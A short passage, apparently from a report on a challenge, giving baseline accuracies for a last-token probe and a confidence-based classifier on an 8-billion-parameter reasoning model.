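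The organisers tried two simple methods on a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. A probe on the representation of the problem's last token was right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, with a reported margin of 7.5 percentage points. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69 per cent of the time, with a margin of about 10 points.
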